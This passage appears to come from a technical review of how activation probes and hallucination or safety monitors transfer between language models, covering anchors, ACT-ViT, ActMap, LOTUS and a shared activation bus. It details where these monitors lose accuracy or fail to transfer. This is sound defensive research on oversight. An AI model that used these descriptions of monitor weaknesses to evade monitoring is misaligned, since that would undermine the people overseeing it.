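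However, Σ has to be estimated, and the estimate has no inverse if there are no more texts than coordinates. Whitening only the directions in which the texts vary doesn't help, because any two of those texts generally have the same inner product, so the similarities don't show which texts are alike. Whitening can also amplify directions that contain little but noise. Svendsen and colleagues therefore blend the covariance with a multiple of the identity (a 15% share), which makes the invariance approximate. A milder fix, in *Relative Representations* (2024), rescales each coordinate separately. This cancels unequal scaling, as in model C, but gives up exact invariance to most rotations.

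Svendsen and colleagues tested their method on GPT-2 (two sizes), TinyLlama and Gemma-3-1B. They checked how often a sentence's nearest list from another model belonged to the same sentence. It did 0.3% to 10% of the time with random anchors and cosine similarity, and 82% to 96% of the time with learned anchors and whitened inner products. Each learned anchor is a weighted average of many texts' activations, with weights trained on other models and reused unchanged in the new one.

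Neither change was enough by itself. Whitening with random anchors often did worse than cosine similarity, and learned anchors hardly improved results with cosine similarity. Random anchors may still be useful for probes, though. The test sentences came from templates, so retrieval depends on fine distinctions that a toxicity probe, for example, can ignore.

### What the similarities leave out

Suppose a linear probe gives the K similarities weights u₁ to u_K. Its score is

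Σⱼ uⱼ cos(h, aⱼ) + b = (Σⱼ uⱼaⱼ/‖aⱼ‖)·(h/‖h‖) + b

This is an ordinary linear probe on the activation after scaling it to length 1, and its weights are a combination of the anchors' activations. The scaling discards the activation's length, so the probe can't distinguish h from 2h. It also can't use any direction outside the span of the anchors. In Llama-3.1-8B, 300 anchors span at most 300 of the 4,096 dimensions.

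The same algebra relates anchors to a fitted map. Let the rows of H be the new model's anchor activations and the rows of G the source model's, both centred and scaled to length 1. A source probe w gives the anchors scores Gw, and using those scores as the weights u produces the probe HᵀGw on the new model. Ridge regression on the same texts would give (HᵀH + αI)⁻¹HᵀGw, which approaches a multiple of HᵀGw as the penalty α grows. Anchors used this way therefore act like a ridge map with a very large penalty. They can't overfit the anchor texts, but they also don't correct for the covariance of the new model's activations. Whitening makes that correction by restoring the inverse, but it requires enough text to estimate the inverse.

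### Ten concepts in five model families

Kim and Han (2026), in *Cross-Family Universality of Behavioral Axes via Anchor-Projected Representations*, tested plain centred cosines on Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B, Mistral-7B, Phi-4 and Gemma-2-9B. (This study is separate from the adapter work by Kim, Mun and Han.) The 300 anchors were short prompts sampled from HELM, a broad collection of benchmarks, 20 from each of 15 scenarios. Kim and Han defined ten behavioural axes, such as harmful versus harmless requests and anger versus joy. For each axis and model, they computed a difference of means from 100 pairs of prompts and took its cosine with every anchor.

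Among Llama, Qwen, Mistral and Phi, the resulting lists for the same axis had an average cosine similarity of 0.79. The lists were most similar for mathematics, at 0.91 or more for every pair of models, and least similar for scientific reasoning, at 0.57 on average.

Kim and Han then trained probes on the anchor similarities from four families and tested them on held-out prompts in the fifth. Averaged over the same group, the probes picked the right one of ten axes 83% of the time and separated the two sides of an axis with a mean AUROC of 0.95. The AUROC was about 1.00 for toxicity and 0.77 for anger against joy. Kim, Mun and Han's per-model probes did somewhat better on anger against joy, but they were tested on other models.

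Some of these figures are probably too high. Most axes come from different benchmarks, so recognising the source can again be enough to tell them apart. Several of those benchmarks also supplied anchors, although no prompt appears in both sets. Kim and Han also chose each model's layer to maximise agreement between families, which requires labelled examples from the new model too. The layer choice matters mainly for the 0.79, because reading every model at five-eighths of its depth gave slightly better detection over all five families.

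Gemma was the exception, with an average cosine of 0.19 with the other four models, ten-way accuracy of 16%, and a mean AUROC of 0.74. The information was still present, since the AUROC for mathematics was 0.97 even though the ten-way probe recognised only 1% of Gemma's mathematics prompts. This looks more like a distortion that moves Gemma's lists away from the others' than a missing concept. Whitening might repair it. Svendsen and colleagues' method reached 82% to 88% retrieval in pairs that included Gemma-3-1B, and Sadeghi and Becker's fitted maps worked for Gemma-3-12B, though both are later models than Gemma-2.

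Kim and Han also converted averaged directions back into steering vectors for Mistral. Going from strong negative to strong positive steering with these vectors raised Mistral's refusal rate by 22 percentage points, compared with 31 for its own vector. The conversion isn't a true inverse, because even between two identical models it would turn v into HᵀHv, which gives more weight to the directions in which the anchors vary most.

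### Moving monitors between models

Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, ran the broadest test of anchors for probes. They join the activations from all of a model's layers into one long vector and measure its angle to the corresponding vector for each anchor. This avoids matching layers between models, but layers with large activations have more influence on the angle. The probes are logistic regressions on these angles, and the anchors are random training examples from the same dataset.

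There were three kinds of task:

- **Trivia.** Just before the model answers a multiple-choice question, the probe predicts the correct option or, in a separate test, the option the model will choose.
- **Safety.** The probe reads the model's reply and predicts whether Llama-Guard-3-8B, a safety classifier, would label it unsafe.
- **Mathematics.** After 128 tokens of a solution, the probe predicts whether the final answer will be right.

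The trivia and safety tests used six Llama, Mistral and Qwen models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. The mathematics test used Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-4B, OLMo-3-7B and Gemma-3-12B. Each model in turn served as the new model. The table gives AUROCs, and its trivia results are for the two-option version of the questions. The ordinary probe reads raw activations at 80% of the model's depth. The last column uses the source probe that did best on the other source models, so choosing it requires no labels from the new model.

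| Task | Own ordinary probe | Own anchored probe | Transferred, average source | Transferred, selected source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct option, TruthfulQA | 0.894 | 0.891 | 0.725 | 0.731 |
| Correct option, MMLU | 0.948 | 0.962 | 0.959 | 0.962 |
| Correct option, SciQ | 0.992 | 0.994 | 0.992 | 0.993 |
| Unsafe reply, BeaverTails | 0.965 | 0.949 | 0.811 | 0.864 |
| Unsafe reply, Toxic-chat | 0.886 | 0.875 | 0.816 | 0.836 |
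| Correct solution, MATH-500 | 0.779 | 0.818 | 0.752 | 0.780 |

The first two columns are close, so a few hundred angles keep nearly all the information these probes need. Most of the loss comes from changing models. Averaged within each kind of task, the selected probes still kept 85% to 99% of the above-chance AUROC of the new model's own anchored probe. In mathematics, they matched an ordinary probe trained on the new model's own labels.

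A control shows that the anchors were necessary. Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B have the same width and number of layers, so a raw probe trained on one model can be used on the other unchanged. On trivia, raw probes averaged 0.48 after transfer, while anchored probes averaged 0.94.

The weak TruthfulQA result comes mainly from Llama-3.2-3B, which answered only 56% of the questions correctly. Probes from the other models averaged an AUROC of 0.46 on this model, although its own probe worked well. Across all the trivia tests, the transferred AUROC had a rank correlation of 0.98 with the new model's accuracy. One explanation is that the transferred probes mostly detect which option the model is about to choose. Probes for that choice transferred almost perfectly (0.98 or better), but the choice poorly predicts the truth when the model is often wrong.

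The pattern was similar across model sizes. A probe from a Llama model with 1 billion parameters scored 0.948 on the 70-billion-parameter version, close to the 0.960 scored by the larger model's own probe. The larger model's probe scored 0.505 on the smaller model.

Bakker and Louizos also tested their frozen probes on models from outside the original groups. Trivia probes scored 0.90 to 0.94 on OLMo-3-7B, Gemma-3-12B and GPT-OSS-20B. Toxic-chat probes scored 0.88, 0.73 and 0.67 on the same three models. GPT-OSS's own anchored probe reached only 0.73 on Toxic-chat, so transfer lowered the score only slightly there. In mathematics, transfer lost almost all of the signal on GPT-OSS, where the transferred probe scored 0.52 and the model's own probe scored 0.79. BeaverTails scores on these models are too noisy to interpret because only 1% to 5% of the replies were unsafe, or roughly 2 to 10 in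 a test set of 200.

For a monitor that must raise few false alarms, transferring a probe also reduces performance more than the difference in AUROC suggests. With the threshold set to flag 10% of safe replies, the new model's own anchored probe caught 82% of unsafe replies on BeaverTails and 66% on Toxic-chat. The selected transferred probes caught 64% and 53%.

Bakker and Louizos acknowledge that transfer can fail even when the new model represents the concept clearly, and they found no reliable way to predict failures without labels. How closely two models agreed on the distances among the anchors had a rank correlation of only 0.15 with the transferred AUROC. They leave long contexts, multi-turn conversations, and images to future work. In a separate test, their anchored probes lost less performance than ordinary probes when fine-tuning changed a model's weights.

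### How many anchors, and which ones?

Adding anchors helps surprisingly little. Kim and Han's ten-way accuracy on Mistral rose only from 83.2% with 75 anchors to 84.3% with 600. Bakker and Louizos saw little change between 100 and 400 anchors on most trivia tests, and on two-option TruthfulQA the AUROC fell from 0.759 to 0.727. In a larger MMLU test, 300 anchors did better than 1,000 (0.768 against 0.747). So the anchors' limited span doesn't seem to be the bottleneck for these concepts. Each extra anchor also adds a weight to the probe, which may let it fit quirks of the source model.

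The anchors can come from a different kind of text than the task. Moschella and colleagues used a classifier of English product reviews with encoders for other languages. When the anchors were Wikipedia sentences instead of translated reviews, the classifier's F1 score fell from 83% to 79% for Spanish and from 78% to 70% for French, and it barely changed for Japanese.

But broader coverage isn't always better. Bakker and Louizos's probes did badly when they moved to a new model and from BeaverTails to Toxic-chat at the same time. The Toxic-chat texts were slightly farther from their nearest anchors than the BeaverTails texts were in the reverse direction, so Bakker and Louizos tried drawing half the anchors from each dataset. At the 10% false-alarm rate, the selected probe then caught 36% of unsafe Toxic-chat replies, up from 25%. But the average AUROC over both directions fell from 0.75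 to 0.70.

Safety probes can still work when many anchors are paired wrongly between models. Bakker and Louizos hid which anchor was which in the new model and tried to match 600 of them using only the distances among them. They matched 21% correctly, compared with 0.16% by chance. Probes using this flawed matching had an average AUROC of 0.79, compared with 0.83 for the true matching and 0.55 for random ones. Perhaps the flawed matching did this well because many of the wrongly matched anchors were paired with similar texts.

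The scale of the similarities can matter more than their number, at least for nonlinear probes. When Bakker and Louizos replaced the logistic regression with a small neural network, the transferred probes' AUROCs fell to 0.58 on BeaverTails and 0.63 on Toxic-chat. They had standardised each similarity with the source model's mean and spread. Using the mean and spread over the new model's own anchors instead raised the scores to 0.77 and 0.78 without any labels. The same change moved the linear probes' scores by only about a point.

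## How does one detector learn from several models at once?

Linear maps and anchors both start with a probe from one model and carry it to another. A detector can also learn from several models together, if the adapters and the shared trunk train on labelled answers from all of them. The fullest test of this design is ACT-ViT, a hallucination detector that Bar-Shalom and colleagues built for the instruction-tuned versions of Mistral-7B, Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. ACT-ViT also reads far more of each model's computation than a linear probe does, so an advantage over probes could come from the sharing or simply from the richer detector. (AUROCs in this section are on a scale of 0 to 100.)

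### The best place to look differs between models

Bar-Shalom and colleagues tested which token and layer a linear probe should read. They trained a separate logistic regression at every layer for each of the first three and last three tokens of the answer, and repeated this for three models on five datasets. On Movies, a set of questions about which actor played which role, the best layers were near the middle of Mistral and Llama but near the end of Qwen. Mistral's best combination was the first token of the answer at layer 14. Probes that read the same token and layer in Llama or Qwen scored about 7 points lower than probes at the model's own best combination.

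Two models can even need opposite ends of the answer on the same task. In the IMDB task, the model labels a film review as positive or negative, and the probe predicts whether the label is right. These are the AUROCs of probes on the first and last tokens:

| Model | First token | Last token |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 97.6 | 95.0 |
| Llama-3-8B | 93.6 | 80.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 81.8 | 93.8 |

Always reading the first token would cost 12 points on Qwen, and always reading the last would cost 13 on Llama.

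The choice of layer may matter less than the choice of token. Lee, Seo and Lim (2026) found in *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* that the best layer was 14 in Llama-3.1-8B, 16 in Mistral-7B and 18 in Qwen2.5-7B. But always using the middle layer lowered the average AUROC only from 95.2 to 94.1. Their probes always read the last token, and their texts were ready-made pairs of factual and hallucinated examples, which probably makes the task easier than judging answers a model has just written.

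A shared detector therefore needs access to many layers and tokens rather than one fixed position, and their activations must be in the same format for every model.

### From activations to a verdict

ACT-ViT starts from all the activations a model computes while writing its answer. If the model has L layers and a width of D, an answer of N tokens gives an activation tensor, a block of L × N × D numbers. Bar-Shalom and colleagues treat this block as an image. The layers are the rows, the tokens are the columns, and the D coordinates take the place of each pixel's red, green and blue values. The blocks are large, and their shape varies with the model and the answer. For a 50-layer model with a width of 4,096, the block for a 512-token answer takes up about 0.2 GB.

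Max-pooling makes the blocks smaller and gives them all the same number of rows and columns. ACT-ViT pads the layers to a multiple of eight, divides them into eight equal groups, and keeps the largest value in each group for every token and coordinate. In a 32-layer model, each group has four layers, and if a coordinate has the values 1, −3, 4 and 0 in those layers, pooling keeps only the 4. The main version keeps 100 token positions at full resolution and fills the unused ones with zeros. For a model with a width of 4,096, the resulting block has 8 × 100 × 4,096 numbers, or about 3.3 million.

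Pooling preserves roughly where a signal came from, but not which of the four layers it was in. It also usually removes large negative values. Coarser pooling reduces accuracy somewhat. On Qwen's answers to HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining several facts, a 4 × 20 grid scored about 86 and the 8 × 100 grid scored 88.

The adapter comes next. If P is the pooled block for model M, the adapter computes

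X = P·W_M

where W_M is a matrix with D rows and 128 columns. The same matrix converts the activation at each of the 800 positions. This makes sense because all the layers share one residual stream, and a transformer uses the same weights at every token. For a width of 4,096, the matrix has 524,288 weights. A separate matrix for each position would bring the total to about 419 million.

If the adapter comes after max-pooling, in general no linear adapter can fully correct for a rotation of the model's activations, because max-pooling keeps only the largest value of each coordinate. Bar-Shalom and colleagues motivate their adapters with permutations, which reorder a model's coordinates without changing its behaviour. An adapter can still undo these after pooling, because max-pooling handles each coordinate separately. To see why rotations are different, suppose two layers in a group have the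 activations (1, 0) and (0, 1), which pool to (1, 1). Rotating them by 90 degrees gives (0, 1) and (−1, 0), which pool to (0, 1). Rotating this back gives (1, 0), not (1, 1). Averaging the layers in each group would avoid the problem, because the average of rotated vectors is the rotated average.

The trunk is a small Vision Transformer, a type of network designed for images. It cuts the 8 × 100 grid into patches (one to four positions each in the jointly trained version) and converts each patch to a vector with a shared linear layer. Learned position codes record where each patch came from. Three transformer layers then combine information across the patches, and the network outputs a score for whether the answer is correct.

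Training compares this score with the label and adjusts the trunk and the adapters together. Each answer updates the trunk and the adapter for the model that wrote it, but no other adapter. Training never compares two models' activations on the same text, so the adapters don't have to convert activations into a general common form. Their outputs only need to be similar in ways that help the trunk detect wrong answers.

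### How much of the gain comes from sharing?

Each of the three models answered questions from five datasets: Movies, IMDB, TriviaQA, HotpotQA, and HotpotQA with supporting documents. Bar-Shalom and colleagues compared each answer with a reference answer and labelled any wrong one a hallucination, including a wrong classification of a film review. Each of the 15 combinations of model and dataset had 10,000 labelled answers for training and validation, and up to 10,000 more for testing.

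The table gives each model's average published AUROC over the five datasets, and the average over all 15 model-dataset combinations. The linear probe uses the layer and token that did best on validation data.

| Detector | Mistral | Llama | Qwen | All 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 79.8 | 81.7 | 85.9 | 82.5 |
| ACT-ViT, trained on one model and dataset | 81.8 | 82.5 | 89.0 | 84.4 |
| ACT-ViT, trained on all 15 combinations | 83.1 | 83.9 | 89.6 | 85.5 |
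| Frozen trunk from the other two models, new adapter | 82.5 | 82.2 | 89.4 | 84.7 |

The jointly trained detector beats the linear probes by 3.1 points. ACT-ViT already gains 1.9 of those points when trained on a single model and dataset, and joint training adds another 1.1. The random seed probably doesn't explain this gain, because the joint version still averaged 85.4 over three seeds.

Most of the richer detector's advantage probably comes from reading many positions, because a nonlinear detector has little to gain at a single one. In *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (2026), a small neural network and a linear probe scored within 1 point of each other in all 12 combinations of model and dataset. But reading more positions can also make a detector worse. Bar-Shalom and colleagues flattened the pooled block into one long list and trained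 an ordinary MLP on it, which averaged 79.2, below the linear probes. With 3.3 million inputs, each unit in the MLP's first layer needs 3.3 million weights, far too many to learn well from 10,000 answers. ACT-ViT avoids this by using the same weights at every position.

The choice of baseline matters when the gains are this small. Lee and colleagues raised the average AUROC of a logistic regression from 92.8 to 95.2 just by penalising large weights, a bigger gain than ACT-ViT gets from its architecture. Their linear probe matched or beat 12 detectors that were more complex. Averaging linear probes from five layers raised the score slightly, to 95.4, while a method that learns how to weight the layers reached only 92.8. Bar-Shalom and colleagues also tuned the penalty on their probes, so an untuned baseline doesn't explain their result. Still, an average of several linear probes would have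 been a stronger baseline than a single probe, especially if the probes read different tokens.

The 1.1-point gain from joint training is harder to interpret because the trunk is trained on data from three models and five datasets instead of one of each, which gives it 15 times as much labelled data. A trunk trained on Mistral's answers to all five datasets might improve just as much without any sharing between models, but the published comparison doesn't include that version.

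The gain is also uneven, with about half of it coming from HotpotQA with supporting documents, where joint training added 4.4 points for Mistral, 2.3 for Llama and 1.8 for Qwen. The average gain over the other 12 combinations was 0.7 points. Joint training improved 12 of the 15 scores, left one unchanged and lowered two.

Joint training raised the MLP's score only from 79.2 to 79.4. The MLP has no adapters and instead pads its inputs to the same width. This fits the idea that adapters make data from other models useful, although the two detectors also differ in other ways.

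### Connecting a new model

Bar-Shalom and colleagues tested whether the trunk works on a model it hasn't seen by leaving out each model in turn. They trained the trunk on the other two models, froze it, and fitted a new adapter for the one left out. The detector averaged 84.7 (last row of the table) and beat the linear probes in 13 of 15 cases. In *Detecting LLM Misbehaviors from the Inside Out*, Frasca, one of ACT-ViT's designers, likens the procedure to ordinary probing with a much more powerful feature extractor. Frasca takes the result as a sign that the trunk has learned patterns of truthfulness that don't depend on the model.

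The new adapter needs labels, though. Bar-Shalom and colleagues fitted it on labelled answers from the new model, separately for each dataset, so each new model got five adapters. Training the whole detector from scratch on the new model with the same labels gives an average of 84.4, so training the trunk on other models first adds only about 0.3 points when labels are plentiful. Most of that gain comes from Mistral on HotpotQA with supporting documents, where the score rose from 65.8 to 68.9. For Llama, the new adapter did slightly worse on average than a detector trained from scratch.

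It is also unclear how much the frozen trunk contributes. A linear probe on a model with a width of 4,096 has 4,097 parameters, counting the offset. The adapter has 524,288 weights, about 128 times as many, so it can learn a lot about the task as well as about the model. Fitting an adapter to a frozen trunk with random weights would test this, but the comparison doesn't include that control. An adapter fitted without labels would avoid the problem because it couldn't learn the task.

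Sharing looks more useful when labels are scarce. In another experiment, Bar-Shalom and colleagues trained ACT-ViT on all 15 combinations except Mistral on HotpotQA. They then froze the trunk and adjusted only Mistral's adapter, using some of the labelled HotpotQA answers. With 1,000 labels, this detector beat a linear probe trained on all 10,000. When both had the same number of labels, ACT-ViT's lead over the probe grew as that number fell.

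The strength of the linear baseline is uncertain because the paper gives its score as 79.9 in one table and 82.7 in another, using two different token positions. More importantly, Mistral's adapter had already trained on labelled answers to four other datasets, including HotpotQA with supporting documents, so Mistral was not a new model in this test. The experiment is good evidence that a shared detector can save labels when a model with a trained adapter gets a new task, but it doesn't show that 1,000 labels are enough to add a new model.

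The zero-shot test, which uses no labels from the combination being tested, has the same limitation. ACT-ViT was again trained on 14 combinations, then applied directly to the fifteenth. It was compared with confidence scores, which are computed from the probabilities or raw scores a model gives to the tokens it writes. ACT-ViT beat the best confidence score in 13 of 15 cases, including by 37 points on Mistral's IMDB answers. But the tested model's adapter was already trained, and the trunk had already seen the other two models' labelled answers to the same dataset. The baseline was also weak, since the best confidence score for each combination averages only about 67. Confidence scores are still a fair comparison for someone who has no labels, because training an ordinary probe requires them.

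### ActMap and LOTUS

Two later studies compared ACT-ViT with simpler ways of summarising the same activations. The first, *ACTMAP* (Dardini and Calegari, September 2026), averages neighbouring coordinates to leave 128, then computes twelve statistics for each layer over the answer's tokens, such as the final value, the spread and the trend. The resulting activation map has 49,152 numbers, 67 times fewer than ACT-ViT's pooled block. It also covers the whole answer, while ACT-ViT uses only the first 100 tokens.

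The comparison covered three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on four tasks: two sets of factual questions, a set of maths problems, and news summaries. Both detectors, ActMap and ACT-ViT, were trained separately for each model and task, and ACT-ViT was tuned with its full search over 24 configurations. ActMap averaged 82.5 and ACT-ViT 82.3, with ActMap ahead in 7 of the 12 combinations of model and task. ActMap's probabilities were also closer to the actual rate of correct answers in 10 of the 12.

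Much of ACT-ViT's advantage over single-position probes may not require a transformer. On Qwen3-8B's answers to TriviaQA, ActMap's small Vision Transformer scored 88.6 or 88.7, depending on the exact test set, and ACT-ViT scored 86.1. Logistic regression on the activation map scored 87.7, and an MLP scored 89.2. Using only the statistics for the end of the answer gave 87.9, so for these short answers most of the useful information was in the final tokens, spread across the layers.

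The main comparison doesn't test sharing because each model had its own ACT-ViT. But Dardini and Calegari also tried using one ActMap detector on several models without an adapter, which is possible because the map has the same shape for every model. Detectors trained on two models and tested on the third scored 51.0 on average, almost exactly chance. A detector moved from Qwen3-8B to the larger Qwen3-32B scored 52.0. As with models of equal width, maps of the same shape don't necessarily have corresponding coordinates.

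Frozen detectors also had trouble with new tasks on the same model. One trained on TriviaQA scored 83.7 on NQ-Open, another set of factual questions, but detectors trained on both sets scored 61.7 on maths and 51.2 on summaries. ACT-ViT's zero-shot results may therefore not extend to tasks that differ much from its training tasks.

*LLM Hallucination Detection via Low-Rank Multilinear Decomposition* (Sharma, Sayem and Ibrahim, October 2026) introduced a detector called LOTUS. It summarises the tokens in each of nine consecutive middle and later layers of the model, using maximums, high and low percentiles, and changes from one layer to the next. A compression step that uses no labels reduces these summaries to 896 numbers, and a random forest (a vote among 200 decision trees) classifies them.

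Sharma and colleagues tested LOTUS on two models and four question-answering datasets, with ten answers to each question. LOTUS beat ACT-ViT on 6 of the 8 model-dataset pairs and by 1.1 points on average, though two of the six wins were by less than 0.2 points. ACT-ViT won on TriviaQA with both models, by 1.1 and 3.1 points. TriviaQA is the largest of the four datasets, with nearly 100,000 answers per model, so ACT-ViT may need more data to do its best. Sharma and colleagues also gave ACT-ViT only 20 token positions, because the answers were short. Going back to 100 positions raised its score on Qwen by 0.3 points on TruthfulQA and 1.2 on TyDiQA-GP, where the questions come with a passage to read, but it still scored below LOTUS on both.

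LOTUS gives further evidence that the best layers depend on the model. Moving its window from layers 15–23 to layers 3–11 raised the TruthfulQA score from 89.4 to 91.6 on Llama-3.1-8B but lowered it slightly on Qwen2.5-7B. Its classifier also transfers poorly between models unless their features are aligned. Without alignment, the classifier scored between 44 and 64 on the other model. Aligning the features with a ridge map fitted without labels raised this to between 77 and 87.

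The study also includes results for a version of ACT-ViT labelled "joint". It scored 2.2 to 5.1 points lower than separately trained detectors in all four cases where Sharma and colleagues used different questions for training and testing. They don't explain which models and datasets this version trained on, so the result is weak evidence. But it suggests that the 1.1-point gain from joint training in the original experiments may not carry over to other datasets, particularly small ones such as TruthfulQA (817 questions) and TyDiQA-GP (440).

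### Wrong answers or hard questions?

A hallucination detector can get a good AUROC by recognising hard questions, even if it can't tell right answers from wrong ones to the same question. Suppose a model gives one correct and three wrong answers to a hard question, and three correct and one wrong to an easy one. A detector gives every answer to the hard question an error score of 0.8 and every answer to the easy one 0.2. Of the 16 pairs of a wrong and a correct answer, the wrong answer scores higher in nine, lower in one, and the same in six. Ties count as half, so the AUROC is 12/16, or 75%. If only answers to the same question are compared, every pair is a tie and the AUROC is 50%.

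Sharma and colleagues measured both kinds of AUROC. When they compared only answers to the same question, ACT-ViT's AUROC fell by 6 to 7 points on TruthfulQA but hardly changed on TyDiQA-GP.

| Model and dataset | ACT-ViT, all answers | ACT-ViT, same question | LOTUS, all answers | LOTUS, same question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, TruthfulQA | 85.4 | 78.5 | 87.8 | 82.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, TruthfulQA | 89.1 | 83.5 | 89.2 | 82.7 |
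| Qwen2.5-7B, TyDiQA-GP | 82.8 | 81.9 | 87.9 | 88.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, TyDiQA-GP | 79.4 | 80.5 | 82.5 | 81.3 |

ACT-ViT still does far better than chance within a question, so it must be detecting something about the answer itself. LOTUS loses a similar amount on TruthfulQA, which suggests the shortcut comes more from the dataset than from ACT-ViT's design.

A related problem arises when different answers to the same question appear in both the training and test sets, because a detector can then remember which questions the model gets wrong. Allowing this overlap raised ACT-ViT's scores by 0.8 to 5.3 points and LOTUS's by 2.4 to 11.9. The original ACT-ViT experiments used one answer per question, so such overlap should be rare there, but for the same reason they can't show how much of the 85.5 average comes from recognising hard questions. That share matters little when deciding which answers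 a person should check, since a hard question is a good reason to check, but it matters much more when picking the best of several answers to the same question.

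## Can a new model be connected without labelled examples?

ACT-ViT fits a new model's adapter on labelled answers, so the adapter can learn the task as well as the model. The Universal Activation Bus, which Kim and colleagues introduced in August 2026, avoids this. Its adapters train only on unlabelled text, and they learn to give the same passage nearly the same vector in every model. Probes come later and read only those shared vectors. (AUROCs are on a scale of 0 to 1 again from here on.)

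### From a passage to a shared vector

The bus's four source models are Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen3-4B, SmolLM2-1.7B and Falcon3-3B. OLMo-2-7B is the new model in the main test. Kim and colleagues kept only candidates with a good linear map to Llama, so their results don't come from an arbitrary set of models.

The fitting text consists of 118,563 documents, 84% of them web pages and the rest instructions, programming problems and school maths problems. Kim and colleagues cut each document at about a dozen of the shared token boundaries described earlier, which gives 1.42 million matched positions. The passage before each cut is one matched text. From each model, they take the activation for the last token of that passage, halfway through the layers (layer 14 of 28 in Llama, layer 18 of 36 in Qwen3).

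An activation h reaches the shared space in three steps:

1. A normalisation N subtracts each coordinate's mean, divides by its standard deviation and whitens the result. Its statistics come from about 200,000 of the model's activations and never change afterwards.
2. The model's encoder adapter, a single matrix A_enc, converts the normalised activation to 3,072 coordinates.
3. A small network Φ_in, which all models share, adjusts the result. It has two blocks, and each adds a correction to the vector it receives.

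The way back has the same parts in reverse order, with a second shared network Φ_out and a decoder adapter A_dec:

z = E(h) = Φ_in(A_enc·N(h))

D(z) = N⁻¹(A_dec·Φ_out(z))

If two models' activations differ by an invertible linear map, whitening reduces that map to a rotation. Whitening also gives every direction about the same variance, so a few outlier coordinates don't dominate the training losses.

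Because Φ_in is nonlinear, nobody can fold the encoder into a linear probe as with a ridge map.

### What the three losses prevent

The self-reconstruction loss penalises the squared error between a model's activation and its reconstruction by that model's own encoder and decoder. This keeps the encoder from discarding information. With this loss alone, though, each model's encoder could arrange the shared space differently, and a probe trained on Llama's vectors would still fail on Qwen's.

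The cross-reconstruction loss rules this out. It encodes Llama's activation for a text, decodes the result with Qwen's decoder and penalises the difference from Qwen's own activation for the same text. It repeats this for every ordered pair of source models. Both reconstruction losses measure errors in normalised coordinates.

One gap remains. Each encoder could write a different constant into some coordinate that all the decoders ignore. Reconstruction wouldn't suffer, but a probe that gave this coordinate any weight would treat the models differently. The contrastive loss discourages such offsets by comparing the shared vectors directly. For a batch of B texts and two models, let s_ij be the cosine between text i's vector from one model and text j's vector from the other. The loss for text i is

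−log[exp(s_ii/τ) / Σⱼ exp(s_ij/τ)]

This loss treats matching as a classification problem in which the right answer for text i is its own counterpart among all B texts. Kim and colleagues used B = 4,096 and τ = 0.07. Suppose a text has a cosine of 0.9 with its counterpart and 0.5 with each of the other 4,095 texts. The counterpart gets about 300 times the weight of any other text, but the others together outweigh it, so its probability is only 7% and the loss is 2.7. If the other cosines fall to 0.1, the probability rises to 96% and the loss drops to 0.04.

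The loss therefore pulls matched vectors together and pushes mismatched ones apart. Wang and Isola (2020), in *Understanding Contrastive Representation Learning through Alignment and Uniformity on the Hypersphere*, proved that as the number of mismatched examples grows toward infinity, the loss splits into one term for each effect. Without the push, the loss could reach zero by giving every text the same vector. With it, giving every text the same vector makes every cosine 1 and gives a loss of log 4,096, or about 8.3.

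The total loss is the two reconstruction losses plus 0.1 times the contrastive loss. Kim and colleagues didn't publish a test that removes the losses one at a time, so it's uncertain how much each contributes. In *SharedSAE*, Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026) removed the cross-reconstruction loss from a related system. Each model's own reconstructions hardly changed, but the variance explained across models fell from 0.60 to 0.04.

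### Adding a model to the frozen bus

To connect a new model, Kim and colleagues freeze the shared networks, the source models' adapters and any probes. They then estimate the new model's normalisation and run matched texts through all five models. For each text x, they average the four source models' shared vectors:

c(x) = [z₁(x) + z₂(x) + z₃(x) + z₄(x)] / 4

Training changes only the new model's two adapters. Their loss is the new model's self-reconstruction error plus ‖z_new(x) − c(x)‖², the squared distance between its shared vector and the average. The distance term moves the new model's shared vectors to where the probes can read them. Training needs no contrastive loss to prevent collapse because the targets c(x) are fixed and differ from text to text. The reconstruction term trains the decoder and pushes the encoder to keep information that the average lacks.

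Without the shared network, the distance term would be an ordinary linear regression, like the maps to a reference model described earlier. The target here is an average of four models, so some of their individual peculiarities should cancel out. The source models also don't have to process the text again for each new model, because the averages can be stored and reused. The averages for 100,000 positions take up about 0.6 GB.

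Freezing the bus reduces accuracy only slightly. Kim and colleagues left out each of the five models in turn and compared this procedure with training all five together. On held-out documents, they took a text's vector from one model and looked for the nearest of 3,600 vectors from another. When OLMo was the model added to the frozen bus, the nearest vector belonged to the same text 99.6% to 99.7% of the time, compared with 99.8% to 99.9% after joint training.

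Retrieval was much less accurate on the texts later used to test the probes. OLMo's accuracy was 61% to 69% on the frozen bus and 64% to 71% after joint training, so freezing does not explain most of the drop. Kim and colleagues attribute it to the many similar texts in these datasets. But the right text was missing from the ten nearest 17% to 20% of the time, so the adapters may also align unfamiliar kinds of text less precisely.

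### Do the probes work on OLMo?

The probe test covers the same nine concepts, or behavioural axes, as Kim and colleagues' per-model probes. For each axis, they ran the 200 training texts through the four source models, which gave 800 shared vectors. They scaled these to length 1 and trained one logistic regression on all of them. Each test set had 200 other texts. They used no vectors from OLMo in training and did not adjust the probes for it.

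The table gives AUROCs, with the range over the four source models where there is one.

| Axis | Shared probe, source models | Shared probe, OLMo | Per-model probes, source models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful or harmless request | 0.943–0.964 | 0.970 | 0.933–0.980 |
| Mathematics | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Science | 0.987–0.999 | 0.995 | 0.989–0.998 |
| Factual questions | 0.991–1.000 | 0.981 | 0.995–1.000 |
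| Sycophancy | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Toxicity | 0.999–1.000 | 1.000 | 0.999–1.000 |
| Sentiment | 0.856–0.959 | 0.968 | 0.867–0.938 |
| Anger or joy | 0.807–0.888 | 0.863 | 0.806–0.884 |
| Bias | 0.956–0.988 | 0.853 | 0.950–0.990 |
| Average | 0.966 | 0.959 | 0.963 |

On the source models, sharing one probe causes no measurable loss in performance. The shared probe's lead of 0.003 is too small to count as a benefit, and there was little reason to expect one, since combining four models' vectors for the same text adds no new texts.

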